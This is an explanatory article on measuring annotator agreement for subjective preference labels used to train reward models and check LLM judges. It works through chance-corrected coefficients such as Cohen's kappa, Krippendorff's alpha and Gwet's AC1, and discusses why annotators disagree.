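# Measuring agreement between annotators on subjective preference labels

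## What preference labels are and what annotator agreement means

A preference label records which of two responses a person thinks is better. Developers of language models collect many of these labels because many of the qualities they want in a response, such as clarity or a kind tone, can't be checked against an answer key. People differ about these qualities, so developers often report annotator agreement, which is how often the people who give the labels (annotators) choose the same response.

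*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on how developers train language models, gives a small example. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. Response A is "Paris." Response B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." Three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, read the question and both responses correctly. Ana and Ben prefer B because it tells them something extra. Carla prefers A because it answers the question and stops. The prompt and its two responses make up one comparison, each annotator's choice is a preference label, and B is the majority label.

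### What developers use the labels for

Preference labels are best known for their use in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to preference labels so that it can score responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a single score r and that P(A preferred) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and if B scores 0.69 higher than A, B has a two-thirds chance.

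The formula has no term for the annotator, so it treats the labels from Ana, Ben and Carla as three draws with the same probability, whatever their reasons. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, only one of which used stored facts about them. A reward model fitted to the 291 strong preferences predicted the choices of people outside its training data 72.8% of the time. A language model that picked the answer it judged better matched their choices 59.6% of the time.

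People also use preference labels to rank whole systems. Visitors to the public site Arena compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and a similar logistic formula can turn their votes into a ranking. Arena sells such tests to companies, and Lambert puts its annualised revenue in 2026 at about $100 million, some eight months after those sales began.

Developers also use the labels to check automated judges, which are language models that choose between responses in place of people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges this way in *Reliability without Validity*. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a much smaller check, in which annotators labelled 96 comparisons and called 39 of them ties. The judge's ranking matched the human preference in 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). These checks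 treat the human label as the standard, so when annotators disagree, the judge's score depends on whose label is used. For example, a judge that prefers the longer answer about Paris would match Ana's label but not Carla's.

### Counting agreement

Percent agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label to the same comparison. Three annotators form three pairs. If Ana and Ben choose the same label and Carla chooses a different one, only one of the three pairs matches. Percent agreement is then 33%, even though two of the three annotators chose the same label.

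With three annotators and two possible labels, pairwise agreement on a single comparison is either 100% or 33%, so it is more informative when averaged over many comparisons. If the annotators label ten comparisons and are unanimous on four and split on six, the unanimous ones contribute twelve matching pairs and the split ones six, for an agreement of 18 out of 30, or 60%. Some of those matches are due to chance, since two people choosing labels by coin toss would match half the time. Chance-corrected statistics adjust for this.

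The vote share, p, is the proportion of the annotator population that would prefer the first response in a given comparison. Among Ana, Ben and Carla, the proportion who preferred the short answer is one third, but p covers everyone the project might have recruited, and three labels give only a rough estimate of it. If 60% of the population preferred the short answer, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators would still prefer the long one about 35% of the time.

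Self-agreement is how often an annotator gives the same label on seeing the same comparison again. It can distinguish between populations that produce the same vote share. Suppose B, the longer of two answers, gets two thirds of the votes. Two thirds of people might always choose B while the rest always choose A, or each person might choose B two times in three. Either way, two annotators picked at random both choose B with probability 4/9 and both choose A with probability 1/9, so they match 56% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry scores are the same. But self-agreement is 100% in the first population and 56% in the second.

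Real annotators seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 51 of them (68%). They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but one would expect stronger preferences to be more stable. Few researchers run this check. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found 56 reporting self-agreement.

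Measuring agreement between annotators requires overlap, comparisons that more than one annotator labels independently. Annotators who confer before answering will match for reasons that have little to do with their own preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are labeling 1,000 comparisons. Each labels 300 alone, and all three label the last 100. Those 100 comparisons yield 300 pairs of labels, and the other 900 don't affect the agreement figure. The memory study had no overlap by design, because each participant judged answers to personal queries based on personal memories. The researchers could therefore measure no consistency except self-agreement.

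### Agreement, reliability and validity

Labels can be good in three separate ways. They show agreement if annotators match each other, reliability if a repeat of the study would give the same result, and validity if they capture what the people who commissioned them had in mind. People often treat high agreement as proof that labels are good, but it establishes only the first of these properties.

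Researchers routinely call statistics that measure agreement "inter-rater reliability", and Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, note that people often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably. They also collect competing definitions of reliability. The standards for educational testing define it as consistency over repeated applications, which is the sense above. A set of guidelines from health research defines it as the variability between the things measured, divided by the total variability of the measurements. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same labels. Suppose that in every comparison nine annotators in ten prefer the longer answer. Two annotators will match 82% of the time, and a second study would find nine in ten again. Yet reliability under the health-research definition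 is zero, because the comparisons do not differ from one another and all the variation comes from the annotators.

A result can be very repeatable even when agreement is low. If 1,000 annotators label the Paris comparison and 667 choose the longer answer, two of them picked at random match only 56% of the time. Yet another 1,000 annotators from the same population would usually choose the longer answer at a rate within about four percentage points of the first group's. Which fact matters depends on whether the project needs individual labels or the overall share.

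Two groups of annotators can each apply a label fairly consistently, but to different items. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) analysed four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, which Google had collected separately in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They measured agreement on a chance-corrected scale, where 0 is what random labelling would give and 1 is a perfect match. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 among annotators in Mexico City and 0.64 among those in Kuala Lumpur, but between the two cities it was −0.03, or effectively none.

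"Awe" showed the opposite pattern. Agreement was only 0.12 within Mexico City, 0.12 within Budapest, and 0.08 between them. Wong and colleagues divide the between-city figure by the geometric mean of the two within-city figures, which gives 0.69. Individuals seldom matched, but the average label for a video was fairly similar in the two cities. These numbers are for emotion labels and do not carry over to preference labels, but the same risk applies. If a project recruits all its annotators in one place, their agreement does not show whether people elsewhere would choose the same responses.

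Labels can have high agreement and reliability without being valid. Suppose the longer answer in the Paris example dates the Eiffel Tower to 1789, a century too early, and the annotators have to pick the more accurate response. Ana, Ben and Carla all pick the longer one because it looks better informed and none of them checks the date, so agreement is 100%. A second set of hurried annotators would probably do the same, so the result is reliable too. But the labels are not valid, because they record which response looks better informed rather than which is more accurate.

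There is decent evidence that people judge this way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate flaws to 40 general questions, and paid crowd workers to compare them. Answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors scored 1025 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and correct answers of about 50 words scored 970. That 55-point gap means the wrong answer wins about 58% of the time. Expert annotators, who labelled a sample of 200 comparisons, ranked the correct answers higher. Crowd workers and experts barely agreed beyond chance, so the study doesn't show weak validity alongside high agreement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes closer to showing both. Its evaluators gave unanimous scores for different reasons, and tended to reward dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible.

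How much surface features mislead people seems to depend on who is judging and what they are reading. Users in *Search Arena* (2025) favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a model of their votes). Users in *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

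High self-agreement does not guarantee valid labels either. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first response would have perfect self-agreement and no validity. Two of the models they tested partly fit this pattern, with self-agreement above 0.95 and a marked bias towards one position. People can be consistently wrong in a subtler way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently for months while judging a different quality from the others.

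When a project asks only which response people like better, two annotators can disagree and both give valid labels. Harvey and colleagues therefore caution that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when annotators judge by preference. Agreement is still worth measuring if the project knows what it wants to learn from it.

### What an agreement figure is for

Projects use agreement figures for at least four purposes: to spot careless work, test the instructions, set a target for models, and describe how opinions differ. Each purpose requires a different overlap in the items annotators label, so projects have to choose the purpose before labelling begins. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, a commentary from medical research, likewise says that clinical investigators should decide before they begin whether they want to measure agreement or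 reliability, and whether to measure it within raters or between them.

To spot careless work, a project needs every annotator to share a fair number of comparisons with others. Someone who clicks at random will match a colleague about half the time, and a handful of shared comparisons is too few to distinguish random clicking from bad luck. The software in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) scores each annotator by combining self-agreement with average agreement with the others, after checking that each pair of annotators shares enough items. Comparisons with an obvious winner work best for this, because a lone vote on a comparison without one, like Carla's for "Paris.", is not evidence of carelessness.

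To test its instructions, a project needs several annotators to label a small batch before the main work starts and a fresh batch after each rewrite. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), high agreement suggests clear instructions and straightforward data, while low agreement may come from an ambiguous task, several valid readings or inconsistent annotators. Agreement can also rise because the instructions override annotators' preferences. If the project tells its annotators to choose the shorter of two correct answers, Ana and Ben will switch to "Paris." and agreement will reach 100%, but the labels will record the rule instead of what Ana and Ben like.

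Developers who use annotator agreement as a target for a model need to measure it on a random sample of the comparisons they will score the model on, since easy comparisons would set the target too high. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and the researchers treated the experts' percent agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. The researchers' own model reached 65.7%, which looks more respectable against that bound than against 100%.

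Describing how opinions differ takes many labels on each comparison, even if that means fewer comparisons. Three labels are too few to tell whether a third of the population or half of it shares an annotator's preference. A hundred labels would place the share who prefer one answer to within about ten percentage points. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" for these differences, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid, and it reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention.

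## Why annotators disagree about preferences and what agreement cannot show

Two annotators may choose different responses because one misread the prompt, or because they want different things from an answer. The labels look the same in both cases. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which explanation fits the data developers use to train reward models. They studied two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had published only one combined label for each comparison, and released the individual labels with the makers' help.

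### How often annotators split

In MultiPref, four annotators labelled each of about 10,000 comparisons. They could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 comparisons, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

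The researchers call a comparison diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. For example, a comparison diverges if Ana finds the short answer about Paris slightly better and Ben finds the long one significantly better, but not if both preferences are slight. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2, and chance-corrected agreement was low in both (0.27 and 0.39).

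These shares depend partly on how many people label each comparison. Suppose 80% of the population prefers the first response in every comparison. At least one annotator will dissent in 48% of comparisons with three annotators, 59% with four and 67% with five, even though the population's opinions are the same in each case. A project that collects three labels therefore can't compare its own share with MultiPref's 39%. HelpSteer2's main release had also filtered out the comparisons with high disagreement, so anyone who used only that release would have thought the annotators more united than they were.

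### What they split over

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The percentages below add up to about 160% for each dataset because a single disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | How much detail to give, such as 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes the better gift |
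| Format | 20% | 32% | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings |
| Task underspecification | 20% | 22% | Which reading of the prompt to answer |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Which of two nonsense-verse recipes reads better |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | How much knowledge to assume |
| Refusal against refusal | 20% | 0% | How to decline or push back |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to help with a request such as how to discipline a pet physically |
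| Refusal against compliance | 5% | 4% | Whether to answer at all |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether the model can do the task, such as a garbled sum |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters |

Some of the clearest cases come from underspecified prompts. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. The refusal categories matter much more in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests.

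The researchers identified the causes of disagreement from their own reading of the comparisons. Three of them coded a further 50 comparisons from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small. Even with 100 comparisons, a frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

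Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts contribute to over 75% of cases. The evidence seems to me too weak to support that conclusion.

All ten causes are features of the prompt or the responses, so there is no category for an annotator who rushed or clicked the wrong button. (The error category covers mistakes by the language model.) Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a coder could easily attribute a disagreement to style when it came from inattention. A useful check would be to code unanimous comparisons the same way. If 38% of those also differed sharply in length, length would explain little of the disagreement.

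### How reward models treat split comparisons

A reward model trained on these labels should make less confident predictions where people disagree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority labels or every individual label. They then recorded the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher, averaged over held-out comparisons.

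| Unseen comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

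The models were almost as confident on diverging comparisons as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref sometimes more confident. This is expected of models trained on majority labels, because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same training label. Training on every label lowered the models' confidence but left it about equal across diverging and agreed comparisons. A probability of 66% is not too high for diverging comparisons, since many of them have a real majority, but the model's probability was hardly higher when no annotator dissented.

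The researchers also tested whether the size of the score gap could identify comparisons with significant disagreement. Shown one of these and one agreed comparison, their single-score models would have identified the contested one 44% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. A model that predicts both an average score and a spread of scores for each response reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences just as accurately. Another model, which predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2, though a developer who relied on it would still misjudge many comparisons.

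On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge likewise named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%). The researchers then used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request that others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some users would object would lose points on all 21. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use such judges.

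### Three projects with 68% agreement

The vote share, p, shows how much agreement a project should expect. Suppose two annotators, picked at random from the population, label the same comparison independently and cannot call a tie. Both choose the first response with probability p × p, and both choose the second with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). They therefore match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

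The expected percent agreement is the average of this quantity over all comparisons. A vote share of 50% gives 50% agreement, 60% gives 52%, 70% gives 58%, 80% gives 68% and 90% gives 82%. So a project with agreement in the low fifties may still have a modest majority on every comparison.

The formula should be applied to each comparison before averaging. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response in half the comparisons and 10% prefer it in the other half. The average vote share is 50%, and applying the formula to that average would give 50% agreement. But every comparison has a nine-to-one split, so the true figure is 82%.

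The formula can also be written as ½ + 2(p − ½)², which shows that agreement depends only on how far the vote shares are from an even split. Three projects can therefore report the same 68% even if their annotators chose for different reasons, or if the same people are always in the minority in one project but not in another.

| Project | How people choose | Percent agreement | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
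| Slips | One response is better, and every annotator picks it with probability 0.8, independently each time | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 68% |
| Close calls | 64% of comparisons split people evenly and 36% are unanimous | 0.64 × 50% + 0.36 × 100% = 68% | 68% to 100% |
| Two tastes | 80% of people always favour one style and 20% always favour the other | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 100% |

In the slips project, more labels would help. A majority of three annotators picks the better response 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. Clearer instructions or shorter sessions might also reduce the slips.

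Most of the close calls have no winner, so collecting more labels would not find one. The project should record those comparisons as ties or keep their vote shares. It also needs to be careful with small samples, because three annotators will agree unanimously by chance on a quarter of the evenly split comparisons. As a result, 52% of all comparisons will look unanimous, and nearly a third of those will really be even splits.

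In the two-tastes project, the annotators disagree because their tastes differ, and nobody has made a mistake. A majority of three favours the more popular style 90% of the time, as in the slips project, but extra labels only make it more certain that the majority label will go against the smaller group's preference. A developer who trains on the majority labels will get a model whose style a fifth of people always like less. Better annotation won't settle whether to accept that, offer a choice of styles or train separate reward models, because that is a decision about the product.

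Self-agreement helps distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, just as it distinguished the two populations in which one answer got two thirds of the votes. It is less helpful with close calls, where it could be 68% if people choose at random between equally good responses, or 100% if half of them firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other.

The spread of vote shares reveals close calls only if the project collects enough labels on each comparison. With three labels, all three projects would have 52% unanimous votes and 48% two-to-one votes, so no analysis of the vote counts could distinguish them. Four labels, the number in MultiPref, would make little difference, with 44% of votes unanimous in the project with close calls and 41% in the other two. With ten labels, the figures would be 36% and 11%.

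### The case for reducing disagreement

Some systems have to make one decision for all their users, as when a content filter blocks a question or lets it through. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that developers should train and test such systems on labels that represent their users' preferences. To get such labels, developers need to remove noise, which the paper defines as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label". Noise can come from tired annotators, unclear guidelines or mistakes by the people running the study.

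Much of their advice is practical: train annotators with a practice round, keep tasks short and try out the instructions in a small pilot.

Instructions can greatly affect agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Percent agreement was 73.9% in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines, and 72.5% in a control group given only a short definition of hate speech. If every post had the same vote share, 73.9% agreement would correspond to a split of about 85 to 15, and 93.7% to a split of about 97 to 3.

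This is good evidence that guidelines can raise agreement, though hate speech labels are not preference labels. It is weaker evidence that the original disagreement was noise, because the control group and the group giving personal opinions did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines probably raised agreement more by replacing those views with a rule than by clearing up confusion.

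Röttger and colleagues think either kind of label can be useful, provided a project's organizers decide in advance which they want. If the organizers want annotators to apply a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has gaps. If they want annotators' own views, agreement can show how subjective the task is, but not how well the annotators worked or how good the dataset is. If they don't choose, the labels will neither follow one rule nor give a clear picture of people's opinions.

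### The case for recording disagreement

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue against writing ever more detailed guidelines. In their experience, such guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in. For example, one set of guidelines for labelling relations in news text told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital in a sentence about her going elsewhere to get away from it.

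Disagreement can also show that an item is unclear. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers to identify the relation between two terms in medical sentences. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split over a sentence about using DDT to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, because it only suggests that antibiotics treat the disease. The split is a reasonable measure of how unclear the sentence is. Close calls in preference data can similarly show, for example, that a prompt has two readings.

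Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, trace disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context, which includes a person's changing state of mind. They oppose testing models only on items that people agree about, because this raises scores while hiding how hard the task is. Their objection applies to Zhang and colleagues' advice to drop divisive prompts. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a benchmark keeps those prompts in a separate set and reports how often the judge calls a tie on them.

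Basile and colleagues also cite a 2021 competition on learning from disagreement. In nearly all cases, the models that took account of disagreement best predicted the full spread of human labels. This result is encouraging but not very surprising, since those models learned from that spread. It does not show that the spread was free of mistakes.

Supporters of this view accept that some labels are simply bad. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* lists separating errors from real variation as an open challenge. Aroyo and Welty partly addressed this by setting aside the least clear sentences, then looking for workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker either. They report that these measures were more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. Checking for agreement with other individual workers is important for preference labels.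 In the two-tastes project, people in the smaller group often disagree with the majority but always agree with each other, so a check against the majority alone could wrongly remove them.

An annotator may also have no preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. Annotators, too, may give an answer because the task requires one. In that case, keeping every label would preserve meaningless choices, and pushing annotators to agree would create a false appearance of consensus.

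People may also disagree about which response is best while agreeing that several are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. There were 107 prompts, many touching on culture or religion, and three people judged each one. On 79% of prompts, a majority found at least two responses acceptable. Picking only the most supported response for each prompt made one response position look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two. Yet responses in the three positions had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73).

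The 79% figure alone can't establish Chua and colleagues' claim that the discarded responses reflect different cultural and practical outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Even so, a label that names only the better response would not have recorded that participants accepted about two-thirds of the responses.

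### Which tasks suit each approach

Kraus and Kroll also accept some disagreement. They place tasks on a scale that runs from facts anyone can observe, through patterns that guidelines can describe fairly well, to judgements that depend on a person's background and beliefs. For preference labels, "which response is under 50 words?" would sit at the factual end, "which follows the instructions more closely?" in the middle and "which has the kinder tone?" at the personal end. If annotators disagree about a word count, one of them has almost certainly made a mistake, but the project should expect them to disagree about tone.

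They also warn against pursuing agreement too hard. Researchers at UCLA wrote a detailed scheme for classifying violence on television and achieved high agreement, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how a project can make a shared decision without high agreement. They had to choose between two filters for a workplace question-answering tool. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 test questions, but mostly because neither flagged anything, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. The stricter filter flagged 988 questions that the other let through. Kraus and Kroll asked people resembling the tool's users whether each of 50 of these questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. After six people were excluded for failing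 an attention check, 80 remained, with about 16 labels per question.

Chance-corrected agreement among these participants was only 0.21, even though they received an example and a practice question. The average answers still leaned towards "yes" on most questions, and the researchers chose the stricter filter. Sixteen labels on a question can give a usable average even when individuals often differ. The weak point is validity, because participants said whether a question was subjective, not whether a workplace tool should refuse to answer it.

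Pursuing agreement makes most sense when a comparison has a checkable answer or the developer has already settled on a rule, as with factual accuracy, required formats and published content policies. Recording disagreement makes more sense for length, tone and creative writing, where a model could give different people different responses. Many comparisons involve both kinds of judgment, so it helps to ask annotators about accuracy and overall preference separately.

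Refusals are harder, because people disagree for serious reasons and the developer usually still needs one policy. A sensible approach is to survey people's views first, then write a rule and train annotators to apply it. High agreement among those annotators would show that they can apply the rule, but only the survey could show how many people would want it.

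## Measuring agreement when annotators choose between two responses

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare a new system with an old one on the same 100 prompts. They work separately and cannot call a tie.

| | Ben prefers new | Ben prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers new | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Ana prefers old | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two annotators chose the same system on 84 of 100 prompts, so percent agreement is 84%. But each picks the new system nine times in ten, so they would often agree even if neither read the responses. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that percent agreement is hard to compare across studies because it rises when annotators have fewer labels to choose from and when one label is much more common than the others.

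Chance-corrected coefficients adjust for this with the formula

coefficient = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from random labelling. The result is negative if the annotators match less often than expected. The six coefficients below differ almost entirely in how they define E, yet for Ana and Ben they range from 0.11 to 0.80.

### Six coefficients and their expected agreement

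Let q be the share of all labels, across all comparisons and annotators, that favour the new system. The vote share p is calculated for a single comparison. Here 180 of the 200 labels favour the new system, so q is 0.9.

Bennett's S, from 1954, assumes that people labelling at random would use every label equally often. With two labels, E is ½, so S = 2A − 1, which is 0.68 for Ana and Ben. S has several other names. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, lists it under Brennan and Prediger and notes that it equals the "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK.

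Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes that random labels would follow the proportions in the data. Two such labels are both for the new system with probability q² and both for the old one with probability (1 − q)². E is therefore 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and pi is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses a separate rate for each annotator. If Ana favours the new system at rate a and Ben at rate b, the agreement expected by chance is E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Both rates are 0.9 here, so kappa is also 0.11.

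Kappa and pi differ when the two annotators choose the new system at different rates. Suppose two other annotators agree on 60 of 100 prompts, 30 for each system. If each prefers the new system on half of the remaining 40, kappa and pi are both 0.20. If one of them prefers the new system on all 40, their rates of choosing it become 70% and 30%. E for kappa then falls to 0.42 and kappa rises to 0.31, while pi stays at 0.20.

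Kappa treats part of the disagreement between two annotators as the expected result of their different leanings. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend pi and related coefficients when a small sample labelled by more than one person is used to estimate the reliability of a larger set that other people labelled alone, because those people will have their own leanings. They see a use for kappa in judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular people agree. For example, a recommendation to buy a share is more convincing from an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst than from two optimists. The choice of coefficient matters less with more annotators. In a study they ran with 18, it made no difference before the third decimal place.

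Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends Scott's pi to more than two annotators. A becomes the share of annotator pairs whose labels match, averaged over comparisons, and q is calculated from all annotators' labels pooled together. The name is misleading because with two annotators the statistic equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. If a paper reports only "kappa" for three annotators, it could mean Fleiss' kappa, the average of Cohen's kappa over the three pairs, or a true extension of Cohen's kappa to three annotators.

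Krippendorff's alpha defines chance agreement as pi does, but with a correction for small samples. It compares the actual disagreement with how often two labels would differ if someone drew them from the pool without putting the first one back. For Ana and Ben, that expected rate is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or 18.1%. Their actual disagreement is 16%, so alpha is 1 − 16 / 18.1 = 0.12. With thousands of labels, the correction becomes negligible. Alpha and kappa also have weighted versions for labels that record the strength of a preference.

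*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduces AC1, which treats chance differently by assuming that annotators guess on only some items. A match is due to chance only if at least one of the two annotators guessed, and a guess matches half the time, so E is half the probability that at least one guessed. That probability can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels divide evenly and 0 when they are all the same. This gives E = 2q(1 − q) = 0.18 and AC1 = 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80.

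| Coefficient | Expected agreement, two labels | Annotators in the original form | Missing labels | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | ½ | Two | Only in extended form | 0.68 |
| Scott's pi | q² + (1 − q)² | Two | Only in extended form | 0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | Two | Only in extended form | 0.11 |
| Fleiss' kappa | q² + (1 − q)² | Any number, with equally many labels on each comparison | Only in extended form | 0.11 |
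| Krippendorff's alpha | As pi, corrected for small samples | Any number | Yes, but drops comparisons with a single label | 0.12 |
| AC1 | 2q(1 − q) | Any number, with equally many labels on each comparison | Only in extended form | 0.80 |

For any level of agreement below 100%, pi is never higher than S, and S is never higher than AC1. The three are equal when q is ½, and the differences between them grow as one label becomes more common than the other.

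S can overstate agreement beyond chance when annotators seldom use some of the labels. *SocialArena* (2026) compares the preference labels of three annotators with uniform guessing among four possible labels. Guessing would make the annotators unanimous on 6% of samples, but they were unanimous on 39% and split two to one on another 53%. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed 57% of the time, which gives an S of 0.42. But if annotators had used two of the four labels equally often and almost never used the others, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and the chance-corrected score would be only 0.13. The counts of unanimous and split samples are compatible with both cases, so a project that uses S should also report how often annotators chose each label.

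### When some labels are missing

Klein describes Gwet's extensions of all six coefficients, which accept any number of annotators and a varying number of labels per comparison. In most of them, a comparison that only one person labelled still helps to estimate q. Klein cites evidence that using such comparisons reduces bias if labels are missing completely at random, but knows of no study of other cases. Preference labels may well not be missing completely at random, since annotators could be skipping the comparisons they find hardest.

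Missing labels also make it unclear what "average agreement" means. Suppose one comparison has two matching labels, and another has five labels split three to two, so four of its ten pairs match. Counting the two comparisons equally gives 70% agreement. Alpha weights each comparison by its number of labels, which gives 57%. Pooling all eleven pairs gives 45%. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which measures agreement between language models acting as judges, describes a similar choice between taking a mean over pairs of judges, which counts each pair equally, and pooling, which gives more weight to pairs that share more items. All of these are defensible, but a project should say which one it used.

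### Matching labels by response instead of screen position

In preference data, "first" and "second" describe only where a response appeared on the screen, so unlike most labels, they may not mean the same thing to every annotator. Projects usually shuffle the order so that a habit of picking one side does not favour one system. Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024) did this in *From Top-Right to User-Right*, when they asked nearly 800 people which of two maps had better-placed names.

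If two annotators saw the two responses in different orders, the project has to convert each label to the identity of the chosen response before comparing them. Suppose Ana sees "Paris." on the left and the longer answer on the right, and Ben sees them the other way round. Both prefer the longer answer, but Ana's label is "right" and Ben's is "left", so a program that compares the raw labels will record a disagreement.

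Over many comparisons, this error removes all the agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben saw the responses in the same order for 50 of their 100 prompts and in opposite orders for the other 50, with 42 of their 84 agreements in each half.

| | Same order (50 prompts) | Opposite orders (50 prompts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same response | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Raw left/right labels match | 42 | 8 | 50 |

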